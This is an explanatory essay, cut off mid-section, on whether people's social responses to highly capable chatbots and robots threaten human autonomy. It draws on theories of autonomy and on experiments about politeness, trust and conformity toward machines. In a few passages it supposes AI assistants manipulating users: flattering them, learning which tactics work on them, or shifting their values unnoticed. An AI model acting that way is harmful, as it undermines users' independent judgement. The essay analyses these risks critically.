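# Do people's social responses to machines with superhuman abilities raise concerns for human autonomy?

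## The argument that superhuman social machines threaten autonomy

People often treat computers, robots and chatbots in ways they normally reserve for other people. They thank them, trust them, go along with their opinions and sometimes grow attached to them. Researchers call these behaviours social responses, and they occur whether or not the machine has anything like a mind. Some of these machines now also outperform the best humans at difficult tasks. Some philosophers and technologists fear that this combination will lead people to stop forming their own beliefs and making their own decisions, and so to lose autonomy, roughly the capacity to govern one's own life. The second International AI Safety Report, by more than 100 experts, includes human autonomy among the things that AI may threaten, according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026).

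An imagined case illustrates the worry. Ruth is an accountant who has spent eleven years at the same firm. A friend has asked her to join a new business, where she would earn less but have more say in how it runs. Ruth also has a damaged disc in her back, and her surgeon has offered an operation that might end the pain or do nothing. One evening she describes both problems to a highly capable chatbot. It asks sensible questions, remembers what she told it last month about her father's illness, and replies kindly and at length. It recommends that she take the job and put off the operation, and she does both.

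Many real people ask such questions. Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them down to about 639,000 from distinct users. A classifier found that people asked what they themselves should do in roughly 38,000 of these, about 6%. The University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice* reports that health and wellness made up 27% of these requests and careers 26%, so Ruth's two questions fall in the two most common categories. The figures don't show how many people followed the chatbot's advice.

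### The argument in steps

Laid out in full, the worry about people like Ruth runs as follows.

1. People treat the system as a social actor, that is, as a partner in social interaction.
2. They believe, often rightly, that the system is more able than they are.
3. Both of these lead them to defer to it: to adopt its judgement because it is the system's judgement, in place of their own assessment.
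4. They cannot check what they accept.
5. So their epistemic independence shrinks (the capacity and habit of forming, checking and suspending beliefs by one's own assessment of reasons), and so does their decision autonomy (making choices that express one's own values and that one could endorse on reflection).

The first three steps are psychological claims that experiments can test. The first has been studied the longest, with psychologists reporting social behaviour towards computers since the 1990s. The argument depends most on the third, because the first two could be true without it. Ruth might chat with the machine as with a friend and believe that it knows more medicine than she does, but still treat its recommendation as one opinion among several.

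The claim that users cannot check what a machine tells them combines two claims. The first is that they have too little time to check so much information. Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist who works on augmented reality, points out in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026) that a conversational system can draw on a nearly endless stock of facts and pick out points that a person could not verify during a conversation. The second is that errors may come without warning signs. A wrong figure for recovery time after disc surgery, for example, may look exactly like a right one. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), who looked at cases from medicine, finance and education, argue that people lose autonomy within a specialised domain when they have no reliable indicators that a system has failed.

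Neither point makes checking impossible for Ruth. She has weeks, and she can ask a second surgeon. She also knows more than the chatbot about some matters. If it tells her that she values independence more than money, she is well placed to judge whether that is true. What she can check therefore depends on the question, the time she has and the effort she is willing to make. But Buijsman and his co-authors raise the possibility that a user's values may shift without the user noticing, which would make even claims about her own values harder to check. Ruth would then be checking the advice against preferences that the advice had already altered.

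The last step is partly a claim about what autonomy is. Even if experiments showed conclusively that people follow capable, friendly machines most of the time, someone could reply that following good advice is fully autonomous. Whether that reply works depends on which account of autonomy is right.

### What autonomy requires

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), the philosopher John Christman describes autonomy as living by reasons and motives that one takes as one's own and that are not the product of manipulative or distorting outside forces. Theories of autonomy usually require both competency, meaning that the person can think rationally, exercise self-control and avoid systematic self-deception, and authenticity, meaning that the desires and values behind the action really belong to the person. The term can apply to a whole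 life or to one part of it, so an addicted smoker may be autonomous in general but unable to control their smoking.

The best-known accounts of authenticity are based on reflective endorsement. Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting to resign, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's desires. He held that a person acts autonomously when she wants to be moved by the desire that moves her and identifies with it wholeheartedly. Gerald Dworkin's related account requires both the capacity to rule oneself and deliberation free from manipulation by others. Philosophers call such theories procedural because they set conditions on how someone came to hold or endorse a desire, not on what the desire is for.

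Ruth may count as autonomous by Frankfurt's standard. If she wants to leave the firm and is wholeheartedly glad to be moved by that wish, it does not matter that the wish formed during a conversation with a chatbot. Critics think this standard is far too easy to meet. A hypnotist could plant in someone both a desire and the approval of that desire, and that person would meet Frankfurt's conditions while under the hypnotist's control. A related objection is that the standard may lead to a regress: if first-order desires need higher-level approval because they might be tainted, the higher-level judgements might be tainted too, and would need approval in turn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt answered first by appealing to a person's "decisive commitments" and later to her satisfaction with her motives, meaning an absence of restlessness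 or resistance. The regress is a practical problem for chatbot users, since Ruth can ask the same chatbot to help her reflect on whether she endorses the decision it recommended.

Christman's own theory deals with the hypnotist case by considering how a desire was formed. On this view, a desire is authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it after reflecting critically on the process that produced it. Feeling alienated means judging the desire negatively or recoiling from it. Suppose Ruth learns a year later that the chatbot tends to recommend whatever option its user already seems to favour. If she feels cheated, her wish to leave was less her own than she thought, but if she is untroubled and says she would have wanted the job anyway, the wish still counts as authentic.

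Paul Benson pointed out that this test misses influences that go so deep that the person would not object to them even with full knowledge. His example is a successful student who has absorbed the fashion industry's norms so completely that she measures her worth by her looks. She would probably endorse the process if someone explained it to her. The same could be true of someone who has consulted a machine about everything since childhood.

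Proponents of relational accounts object that philosophers too often pictured the autonomous person as self-sufficient. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, Natalie Stoljar sorts these accounts into two groups. On causal accounts, relationships with parents, teachers and friends enable people to become autonomous, and bad relationships or oppressive conditions can stunt that capacity. Constitutive accounts include social conditions in the definition of autonomy. Marina Oshana, for instance, holds that an autonomous person must have actual power and authority over the choices that matter to the direction of her life, whatever her state of mind.

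The standard hard case is Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife. She wears the clothes her husband prefers, moves to the city that suits his career, and tends not to form her own interests and values. When she does, she counts them as less important than his. She is content with this and endorses her deference wholeheartedly, so Frankfurt's account seems to imply that she is autonomous. Many feminist philosophers reject that conclusion. Others, such as Andrea Westlund, allow that even a commitment to a subordinate role can be free and authentic, as long as the person is prepared to answer to others for it.

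Deference to a chatbot can be occasional or habitual. Ruth defers on two questions in one evening. Someone who brings every choice to the chatbot, and no longer has a view until it has answered, is much closer to Hill's wife, with the chatbot in the husband's place. The two cases differ in habit and scope. Diana Meyers calls the ability to decide in particular situations episodic autonomy, and the ability to settle large questions, such as whether to pursue a career, programmatic autonomy. A person could keep the first and lose much of the second.

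### Influence without loss

None of these theories treats influence itself as a loss of autonomy, so the useful question is how the influence works. People get their values mostly from other people, and a theory that counted only uninfluenced choices as autonomous would imply that nobody is.

The chatbot might point out that Ruth's pension would vest if she waited five months. She can understand, check and weigh that reason, and if it changes her mind, she has governed herself with better information. Or the chatbot might wear her down with flattery until resigning feels courageous. That would bypass her judgement, and every account above gives some reason to object to it. Much real advice-taking falls between these cases. Ruth may accept the view about her back simply because she thinks the system knows more than she does, as she might accept a surgeon's. She has not assessed the medical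 reasons, but she may have had good reasons for choosing this source. Philosophers disagree about whether such deference reduces her autonomy. Some hold a view called preemption, according to which a real authority's judgement should replace one's own reasons.

In *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (2023), Carina Prunkl divides autonomy into authenticity (a person's beliefs, values and motives are her own) and agency (she can act on them and has meaningful options). AI can damage authenticity through manipulation, deception, or adaptive preferences, where people come to want whatever a system offers them. It can damage agency by closing off opportunities, restricting liberties, overriding people for their own good, or making them worse at deciding once they routinely hand decisions over. The chatbot might have distorted what Ruth wants, or it might leave her wants unchanged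 but, over the years, weaken her ability to make decisions.

Drawing on Christman, Prunkl also argues that researchers cannot determine whether a system manipulated its users just by observing their behaviour. Researchers would have to give users the chance to reflect and then see whether they still endorse their decisions. An experiment showing that people changed their answers to match a machine's measures reliance, and a further argument or measurement is needed to show that they lost autonomy.

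### When delegation adds to autonomy

In *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy* (2021), Paul Formosa argues that machines can make decisions without taking autonomy from humans, because autonomy is not a fixed quantity divided between them. He writes about social robots, which express and respond to emotion and which people see more as agents than as tools. In one of his examples, an elderly woman named Sally cannot walk and would like a cup of tea while she reads her novel. A robot that finds its own way across the room lets her do something she otherwise could not. If she had to steer it by remote control, she would have more control over the robot but less over how she spent her afternoon, because she would have to steer when she wanted to read.

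Formosa finds three ways in which robots can add to autonomy: they can make more valuable ends available, strengthen the skills and attitudes people need to govern themselves, and help people make choices that are more authentically theirs. The second and third depend partly on the robot's social manner. A machine that seems to take someone's goals seriously might build up her trust in herself, and one that detects that she is furious might delay carrying out a drastic order until she has calmed down. So the social manner that the argument treats as a danger could sometimes support autonomy. The evidence Formosa can cite is limited, though. One experiment found that rejection by a robot lowered people's self-esteem, which at least suggests that a robot's apparent attitudes matter to them. A review of robots for older adults found signs of less loneliness and anxiety but few high-quality studies.

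Robots can also harm autonomy in five ways. They can leave people with fewer valuable ends of their own, weaken their skills through disuse, make their choices less authentic, render their autonomy fragile by making it depend on a company and its software updates, and disrespect them, for example by manipulating them. In Formosa's examples, whether a robot helps or harms depends mostly on how important the decision is. A businessman who lets a robot pick his shirt has more time to read documents for his meeting. But if the robot chooses whom he dates or which school his child attends, he no longer controls something central to his life, and Formosa counts this as a loss even if the man opted in and the robot chooses well.

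A procedural theorist would challenge Formosa's last point. If the father knows what the system does and, having thought it over, stands by letting it choose the school, it is not obvious what autonomy he has lost. Formosa's verdict fits better with Oshana's view that autonomy requires actual power over the choices that shape a life. The disagreement matters for Ruth because her questions are important and she chose to consult the chatbot.

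Her position also differs from the father's in that the chatbot only advises her, and she makes the decision. Formosa describes this as a design with a human "in the loop", where nothing happens until a person chooses. But he adds that automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated systems, can seriously weaken this safeguard. A person who always accepts the recommendation is in much the same position as someone who is never given a choice.

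### What "superhuman" means

An ability is superhuman when it exceeds that of the best humans at a stated task. A program that can beat every living Go player may be unable to give advice on back surgery. Writers on this subject often shift between three standards, which are matching humans, beating the average human and beating the best humans, and this affects the argument. Rosenberg's 2026 chapter reports that AI systems have exceeded average human abilities since 2021 on benchmarks for summarising text, writing software, medical diagnosis and mathematical problem solving, which is well short of superhuman. *Understanding Cognition-Induced Risks in Agentic AI Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes current language models as comparable to humans in open-ended reasoning and planning, and as human-level negotiators in games of diplomacy. It also credits them with college- to graduate-level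 results on tests of science and medicine. Both descriptions understate what the strongest systems of late 2026 can do, especially in mathematics.

The second step of the argument depends on a third standard, which is whether the system is better than this user at this question. A chatbot need not surpass the world's best spinal surgeon to know far more than Ruth does about discs. But whether she should accept months of recovery for a fair chance of less pain depends on what she cares about, and no benchmark ranks the best humans at answering that. The same is true of most of what is at stake in the job. If Ruth concludes that a system that knows so much medicine must also know how she should live, she is extending a justified belief about its medical ability to a question that nobody has shown it can answer well.

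### Rosenberg's "cognitive supremacy"

Rosenberg most bluntly claims that ability alone will bring deference. He describes AI assistants in glasses and earbuds that see what the wearer sees and quietly give advice all day, and he lists several advantages such an assistant would have over its user. It would have information about her tastes and history, while she would know nothing real about it. It could interpret her facial expressions, but any emotion in its own voice would be fabricated. Over many conversations, it could also learn which tactics work on her.

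The item on his list most relevant to Ruth is "authority asymmetry". Machines will have reached what Rosenberg calls cognitive supremacy once it is clear to people that their assistants are much smarter than they are in nearly every area and find better answers to everyday problems almost instantly. He worries that many people will then "blindly defer" and stop using their own critical thinking. He later speaks of "real or perceived" supremacy, so a system would only have to seem superior to have this effect.

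Rosenberg supports the prediction with an analogy. People often defer to human experts and authorities, so he expects them to defer to machines that seem even more expert. The analogy is plausible but could fail, because people choose their experts, drop them after bad advice and hold some of them legally responsible. They may also be readier to doubt a machine than a doctor. Rosenberg presents no experiment in which people faced a system that they believed to be superior in every respect. His chapter also combines two dangers that are worth separating. His main subject is manipulation, in which a company or government uses the assistant to push a product or an opinion, and deference makes that easier. The other danger is that people could lose autonomy even to a system meant to help them, which is what would have happened to Ruth if she has lost any, since her chatbot has no sponsor.

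Wang and colleagues focus instead on sustained emotional and intellectual contact with language models, which they say blurs the boundary between tools and social actors. They argue that this can undermine independent judgement during ordinary use, without any explicit manipulation. One remedy they propose is to make the systems sound less like people. That would protect Ruth if the chatbot's kindness swayed her. But if she followed it because she thought it knew best, a curt machine with the same knowledge would have influenced her just as much.

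### Three causal claims

The worry thus contains three claims about cause and effect, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

The first claim is that people defer more to a system that seems like a person. To test it, researchers would hold the system's ability and advice constant and vary social cues such as a name, a voice or a warm tone.

The second is that people defer more to a system when it seems more able. Here the system's manner stays the same, while its performance or what people hear about it varies.

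The third is that social cues and superhuman ability have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of people follow a plain system of ordinary ability, 30% follow it when it has social cues, and 45% follow a plain system that they believe to be superior. The cues add 10 points and the perceived superiority adds 25, so if the effects simply add up, 55% should follow a system with both. If 75% did, the combination would have an additional effect, and machines that are both social and superhuman would pose a problem that machines with only one of these traits did not. If only 45% did, social cues would make no further difference once people think a machine knows best.

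## Whether people really treat machines as social actors

The argument begins with the claim that people treat a system like Ruth's chatbot as a partner in social interaction. The best-known evidence comes from Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University, and his colleagues. In the early 1990s they began repeating experiments from social psychology with a computer in place of one of the people. They summed up the results in the phrase "computers are social actors", which became the name of a line of research. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) describe the method as taking a published result about how people treat each other, replacing "person" with "computer", and running the experiment again.

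An early paper, *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia*, reports that computer-literate people considered praise of a computer more valid when it came from another computer than when it came from the computer itself. They also treated different voices as distinct agents.

### The politeness experiment

The most famous experiment in the series tests a rule of etiquette. People usually answer more kindly when someone asks how well he is doing than when a third party asks about him. Reeves and Nass give the example of Ed Koch, a mayor of New York who liked to ask voters "How am I doing?" and would have heard kinder answers than a newspaper's pollster. The researchers wanted to know whether people would show the same courtesy to a computer that asked about itself.

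Each participant sat alone at a computer that showed only text and buttons, and the session went as follows.

1. The computer presented 20 facts about American life, for example that 30% of teenagers kiss on the first date. Participants marked how much they already knew about each. The researchers said that these answers would affect which facts came next, but everyone saw the same facts in the same order.
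2. The participant took a test on the material.
3. The computer showed which answers were right, along with a message saying that it had done a great job as a tutor.
4. The participant rated the computer's performance on 22 adjectives, such as "accurate", "friendly" and "helpful".

The groups differed only in where they gave their ratings. Half the participants used the computer that had just taught them, and the other half answered the same questions on another computer across the room. Those who used the teaching computer rated it more positively on 20 of the 22 adjectives. Their ratings also varied less, as one would expect if people were giving polite answers instead of their honest opinions, which would differ more.

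When the researchers replaced the second computer with a paper questionnaire, people were again more candid on paper. Using recorded voices instead of text produced the same pattern. The samples were tiny, with about ten people per group by either published account. Reeves and Nass describe 22 people in the first experiment, while the journal article by Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) describes two studies of 30 people, each split into three groups.

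### Why anyone would be polite to a computer

After the experiment, the researchers told participants what result they had predicted. All of the participants replied confidently that they had not changed their answers to be polite to a computer and never would. Reeves and Nass believed the participants had not been polite deliberately, and concluded that the politeness was automatic.

Nass and Moon developed this explanation in *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000), taking the idea of mindlessness from the psychologist Ellen Langer. In a mindless response, something familiar sets off a habit, and the person overlooks the facts that make the habit inappropriate. A machine that uses words, responds to what people do and performs a human job such as tutoring may be familiar enough that people are polite to it out of habit, even if they believe nothing false about it.

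Reeves and Nass had offered an evolutionary explanation. For almost all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, so people evolved to respond automatically to social behaviour, and they respond to modern media with the same "old brains". The two explanations differ on whether the effect could fade, because an evolved reflex should survive a few decades of personal computing, whereas a habit can change once people learn new ones for dealing with machines.

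Nass and his colleagues rejected the explanation that people are polite to computers because they think computers have minds. Their participants used computers every day, and many could program, so they were unlikely to think that a tutoring program had feelings to hurt. In *Computers Are Social Actors*, a talk at Stanford, Nass (1992) had described the results as anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities to something that isn't human, but he and his colleagues later used that word only for a sincere belief that a machine has such qualities.

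Perhaps people were being polite to the programmer. Reeves and Nass reply that no participant reported thinking of the programmer. Those who used two computers also assumed that the same person had programmed both, so they had no reason to be franker on the second. But if people can be polite without realizing it, they can also be unaware of a vague sense that somebody wrote the program, and asking them about programmers wouldn't necessarily reveal it.

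Another possibility is that people adopt what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. A chess player who thinks that a program "wants" her queen may predict its moves well, whatever she believes about its inner life. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews this idea alongside the ELIZA effect, named after an early chatbot whose users credited it with understanding and empathy that its simple workings did not justify. The intentional stance explains why people describe machines in psychological terms. It is less clear why it would make people tactful towards machines, since tact doesn't help to predict what a machine will do.

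Lombard and Xu suggest that mindlessness and anthropomorphism can be combined in one theory, which seems sensible for chatbots. The same person might thank a chatbot out of habit and later seriously wonder whether it understands her. The difference matters because a notice reminding her that she is talking to a machine could correct a false belief, but would probably do little to change a habit that never depended on one.

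### The replication that failed

*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) reports the first direct replication of the politeness experiment, run in the Netherlands with 132 participants whose average age was about 23. After the computer had tutored them, tested them and praised itself, 74 participants rated it on the same computer and 58 rated it on an identical one in the next room. Heyselaar used the original scripts, in which the computer calls itself "this computer" and never "I", but left out the paper questionnaire because a change of medium might itself affect answers.

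In the original study, the average rating on a ten-point index was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the different one. In the replication, it was 5.7 on both. The ratings in the 1990s also varied less on the same computer, but those in the replication did not. Heyselaar chose a sample large enough for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, and the original effect was much larger. The replication could have missed a small effect, but its result is hard to reconcile with Reeves and Nass's claim that *all* people respond this way automatically, whatever their experience.

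Heyselaar's explanation is novelty. In the early 1990s, even people who used computers daily mostly wrote documents and emails, so a computer that taught them and then praised itself was unfamiliar in a way it isn't today. If that is right, chatbots and robots should also stop seeming like social actors as people get used to them. Heyselaar cites a study in which people talked to a chatbot for three weeks and found it less likeable and less believable with each conversation.

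The results can also be read differently. If people had stopped being polite to computers, the rating on the same computer should have dropped towards the franker rating of the 1990s. Instead it hardly moved, and the rating on the different computer rose to about the same level. Heyselaar mentions that this may be because people now tend to assume that all devices are connected. Participants may have thought that the first computer could access what they wrote on the second, and so been polite on both. Comparing scores from different countries and decades is risky, and perhaps the Dutch students just liked the tutor. But the experiment can't rule out that people are still polite to computers and just no longer think of a second computer as separate from the first.

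### Novelty or better cues

Other studies make it doubtful that people treat machines *just like* people. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) kept an interviewer's behaviour the same and changed only whether participants thought the interviewer was a human or a computer. People made more effort to engage or appease the "human". FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a failed 2020 attempt by Leichtmann and Nitsch to find similar politeness towards robots. *One size fits all?* (2026) reports that people behaved less considerately towards robots than towards humans in a task designed to measure such behaviour, even after the researchers adapted it for robots.

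The argument about autonomy doesn't depend on people treating machines exactly like people, though. Ruth could treat her chatbot as much less than a friend and still give its opinion more weight because of its manner. It matters more whether social responses to chatbots will fade as the novelty wears off, or persist because chatbots are much better at acting socially than the old desktop computers were.

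*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) gives both reasons to expect social responses to large language models, the systems behind modern chatbots: they are still new, and they give more advanced social cues than a desktop computer could. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) adds that the original experiments typically involved a single session with a machine that followed fixed rules, while chatbots can adapt to their users and remember them. We can't learn from the politeness experiment how people react to a machine that remembers them, as Ruth's chatbot did when it remembered her father's illness.

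The evidence that richer cues make the difference is mixed too. Reeves and Nass found no more politeness towards a computer with a voice than towards one with plain text, and concluded that people need very little prompting to respond socially. With about ten people per group, however, they could easily have missed a moderate difference. A more recent study of customer-service style, *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions*, closely repeated a 2019 experiment on chatbots that write in a personal, conversational way. This style still made users feel more strongly that someone was there, but the effects were generally smaller than in 2019, perhaps because people had grown used to it. Researchers could separate the effect of the cues from that of novelty by following the same users for years, since the novelty would wear off while the cues stayed the same.

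### What people believe about the minds of chatbots

People can be polite to a machine out of habit, without noticing and without believing it has a mind, but some people do believe, after careful thought, that a machine has one. ScienceAlert's *Is AI Conscious?* (2026) reports, for example, that the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins suggested in a May 2026 opinion piece that Claude may be conscious.

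Most people seem to be far from agreeing with him. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults in May 2024. It defined subjective experience as perceiving and feeling things from one's own point of view. Some respondents estimated the probability that AI systems already had it or would have it by certain dates.

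| Date | Median estimate, US public | Median estimate, AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5% | 1% |
| 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| 2100 | 60% | 70% |

The average estimates for 2024 were 16% for the public and 12% for researchers, much higher than the medians, so a minority must have given far larger numbers. These figures describe the public as a whole, and heavy users of chatbots may think differently. The survey is also more than two years old and predates far more capable systems.

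That last point matters because many people connect ability with subjective experience. Most of the public respondents thought an AI would need such experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. Among the researchers, there was no ability on the list for which a majority thought this. Someone who believes that only a feeling being could be a good therapist, and who then gets excellent advice from a chatbot, can either decide that the chatbot feels something or give up the belief. If many people choose the first, more capable machines will also seem more like people, and it will be harder to separate the effects of ability from those of social cues.

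### Describing a machine as autonomous or sentient

Experiments can show how such beliefs affect people, or at least their attitudes. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which a total of 2,702 participants read a description of an AI as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. "Autonomous" here means that the *machine* governs itself, and "sentient" means that it can sense and feel.

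Both descriptions made people attribute more of a mind to the AI, but sentience had a larger effect. It also did more to increase moral consideration, meaning concern for how people treat AI systems, while autonomy did more to make AI seem threatening. People who read that the AI was sentient also tended to assume it was autonomous, more than the other way round. Neither description consistently changed support for regulating AI.

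The experiments measured what people thought about a machine they had only read about, so they can't show whether anyone would follow its advice. They do suggest that humanlike qualities can have opposite effects, whereas the argument tends to assume that all of them attract people. Ruth might treat the chatbot with more care if it seemed to have feelings, but if it seemed to have its own goals, she might become more suspicious of its advice about her job and presumably defer to it less.

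### Which social responses could affect autonomy

Courtesy by itself does little to limit Ruth's independence, because she can thank the chatbot warmly and then ignore its advice. The politeness experiment measured what people told the machine, and they may have privately thought the tutor was mediocre. Courtesy would matter to her independence if it stopped her from asking awkward questions, such as what evidence the chatbot has for postponing the operation, but the experiment didn't measure that.

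Trust bears more directly on autonomy. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026), a review of work on moral language and politeness in chatbots, notes that people judge polite systems more trustworthy. A system's politeness is not evidence that its advice is correct, so trust gained this way is poorly founded. Still, trust is an attitude, and researchers have to measure separately whether it changes what people do.

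The mental capacities people attribute to a machine also matter. Freire and colleagues distinguish agency, such as planning and self-control, from experience, such as feeling pain and pleasure. Ruth has some reason to accept the chatbot's judgement if she believes it has understood her situation, whereas believing that it can suffer gives her a reason to be kind to it. Freire and colleagues warn that anthropomorphism can compromise epistemic autonomy by leading users to interpret a system's output as the product of a humanlike mind. That danger comes mainly from mistaken beliefs about what the system understands.

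Moral concern could still influence decisions. Someone might keep using a companion chatbot because deleting it feels cruel. The effect on her autonomy depends on whether she would stand by that concern after learning how the chatbot works and why its makers designed it to act as it does. For now the concern seems modest. Even when Dreksler and colleagues asked about AI systems that definitely had subjective experience, support for protecting them was much lower than for protecting animals, and closer to that for protecting businesses.

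Attachment is already fairly common. In a survey reported in Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026), 27% of US adults who use the internet had significant social or emotional interactions with language models. A third of these, or about 9% of adult internet users, considered the system a friend. The 27% is a broad category that includes people who ask for advice on important life issues, as Ruth did. Pew Research Center, which surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, asked more narrowly about emotional support and found that one in ten used chatbots for it. An attached user could lose autonomy if fear of losing the chatbot began to shape her decisions, but a single laboratory session is too short for this to appear.

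Conformity bears most directly on autonomy, because it means changing one's judgement to match someone else's. Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, asked 56 students to rank 12 items by their value for survival in the desert. The students then exchanged views with a computer and ranked the items again. The researchers told half the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the other half that they would be judged on their own work. Separately, they told some students that they were on the "blue team" with the computer, but this label had no detectable effect. Students who expected a shared evaluation felt more like teammates, thought the computer's information was better and friendlier, and moved their final rankings closer to the computer's, although the information was identical for everyone.

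The students whose results were tied to the computer's may have had a practical reason to compromise. The experiment also had no group with a human partner, so the comparison with human teams rests on earlier studies. But superior ability can't explain the difference between the groups. The researchers had said that the computer might lack some of the information it needed, and they produced its ranking by rearranging each student's own list according to a fixed rule. For example, the item a student ranked second was always fifth on the computer's list.

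## How believing a machine is more able changes conformity

Unlike the students in the desert experiment, Ruth has good reason to think the machine knows more than she does, at least about spinal discs. If she follows its advice for that reason, she is responding to its ability rather than to a feeling that they are on the same team.

### Two reasons to conform

Following Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard, psychologists distinguish informational conformity, in which people go along with others because the others may know better, from normative conformity, in which they do so to gain acceptance or avoid rejection. According to *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026), normative pressure tends to grow when other people are watching and when the relationship will continue, whereas informational influence can change what someone privately believes.

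Each has a classic experiment. In the 1930s, Muzafer Sherif showed people a still point of light that seemed to move in a dark room, and asked how far it had moved. Nobody could tell, and in groups people's estimates drifted towards the group's average. Solomon Asch's task in the 1950s was easy by comparison. Students had to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth, after several people secretly working for Asch had all named the same wrong line. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) reports that Asch's students went along with the group on 32% of these trials, though a quarter of them never did.

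Most of Asch's students probably still knew which line was right, whereas Sherif's participants seem to have changed their minds. *Social influences in the digital era* (Riva, Aureli and Silvestrini, 2022) describes a later repeat of Sherif's experiment in which people tested alone after 28 days still gave the group's answer. Informational conformity therefore affects people's beliefs more deeply, but it is also more often sensible, since other people often know better.

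Ruth consults her chatbot in private, which should weaken any normative pressure, but some may remain because it remembers her and she will talk to it again tomorrow. Schreuter, van der Putten and Lamers (2021), in *Trust Me on This One*, also describe what the psychologist Herbert Kelman called identification, in which people accept influence from someone they like and respect because they value the relationship. A kind chatbot might influence Ruth this way even if she isn't afraid it will reject her.

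### Measuring how far people move

Many experiments on advice have three stages. A participant gives a first estimate, sees someone else's, and then gives a final one. Researchers can then calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose Ruth guesses that her friend's business will take £100,000 in its first year. The chatbot estimates £200,000, and she changes her guess to £170,000. She has moved £70,000 of the £100,000 between the two estimates, so the weight she gave the advice is 70/100, or 0.7. A weight of 0 would mean that she ignored the advice, 1 that she adopted it completely, and a negative weight that she moved away from it. If the chatbot's estimate had been the same as hers, the weight would be undefined, because the formula would divide by zero.

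Giving an adviser's estimate a high weight can be reasonable. If two estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the most accurate combination on average gives the advice a weight of s²/(s² + a²), where s is the typical size of the person's own errors and a is the typical size of the adviser's. This weight is 0.5 if the two are equally accurate and 0.9 if the adviser's errors are a third as large. Someone who wants only accuracy should therefore nearly copy a far better forecaster. With human advisers, people usually give too much weight to their own estimates, as Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) note in *More Isn't Always Better*.

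But Ruth has only a belief about how large the chatbot's errors are, which may come from experience, the chatbot's manner or something she read. A weight of 0.7 also doesn't show how she arrived at it. She might have checked the chatbot's assumptions about rent and wages, or felt that £170,000 was a polite compromise.

### Robots and peer pressure

If machines exert normative pressure, people should sometimes agree with a machine's answer even when they can see it is wrong. Vollmer and her co-authors tested this with Asch's line-judging task and three small humanoid robots. They split 60 adults into three equal groups. One group did the task alone, one did it with three people secretly working for the researchers, and one did it with the robots. On 12 of the 18 trials, the three people or robots all gave the same wrong answer.

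The human companions made adults less accurate on those trials, and 83% of the errors in that group matched the companions' answer. The robots had no detectable effect on adults. The researchers then tested 43 children aged seven to nine, about half of them with the robots. When the robots were wrong, the children with them did worse than those working alone, and 74% of their errors on those trials matched the robots' answer. They did no worse when the robots were right, so the robots hadn't simply distracted them.

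Vollmer and colleagues take the adult result as evidence against the claim that everyone automatically treats machines as social beings. But with 20 adults in each group, they could have missed a modest effect. They didn't ask participants how well they thought the robots could see, and they didn't include a group of children with human companions. The children may also have been deferring to the adult who brought the robots into their school. That would still matter in practice, because most machines children meet will come from an adult or a company.

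A later paper, *Adults still can't resist* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2022), complicates the conclusion about adults. It argues that people rarely face a group of robots alone, and reports that one robot did produce normative conformity when it was a member of a group. A robot that disagreed with the group and gave the correct answer also made people more accurate, though less so than a human dissenter did.

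Other robot experiments disagree too. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) contrasts a study by Brandstetter and colleagues, who found no significant conformity to robots, with one by Salomons and colleagues, who did. Participants in the Salomons study conformed in about a third of the rounds of a game, and the researchers concluded that people thought the robots might be better at it. One common explanation for the different results is that the game's questions had no objectively correct answer, so participants had more reason to doubt themselves. This can't be the whole explanation, because Brandstetter's team also included ambiguous lines and still found no significant conformity.

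Lucas and colleagues compared informational and normative tactics more directly in an experiment that Riva and his co-authors describe. Participants ranked ten artworks, discussed them briefly with an artificial agent that used one of the two tactics, and could then change their ranking. Only the informational tactics worked. For adults, then, machines seem to produce informational conformity more reliably than normative conformity.

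### Changing what people believe about the machine

*In search of a Goldilocks zone for credible AI* (Allan, Oren and colleagues, 2021) varied both how good the machine seemed and how well participants could do without it. In three experiments, 296 people studied pictures of household scenes for either 30 seconds or two minutes, then answered questions with two options, such as whether the kettle was black or grey. On many questions, they first saw a partner's answer. The researchers told some participants that the partner was an image-classifying AI and others that it was a person. They measured conformity as the difference between a participant's accuracy after the partner answered correctly and after it answered wrongly.

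In the first experiment, the researchers told participants that their partner was right either six or eight times out of ten. In fact, the partner was right half the time, no better than chance. People conformed more to a partner with the better reputation, and reputation mattered equally for AI and human partners. People also conformed more when they had seen a picture only briefly. Compared with people who had a human partner, those with an AI partner rated their own memory as less reliable relative to their partner's, although both partners were equally accurate.

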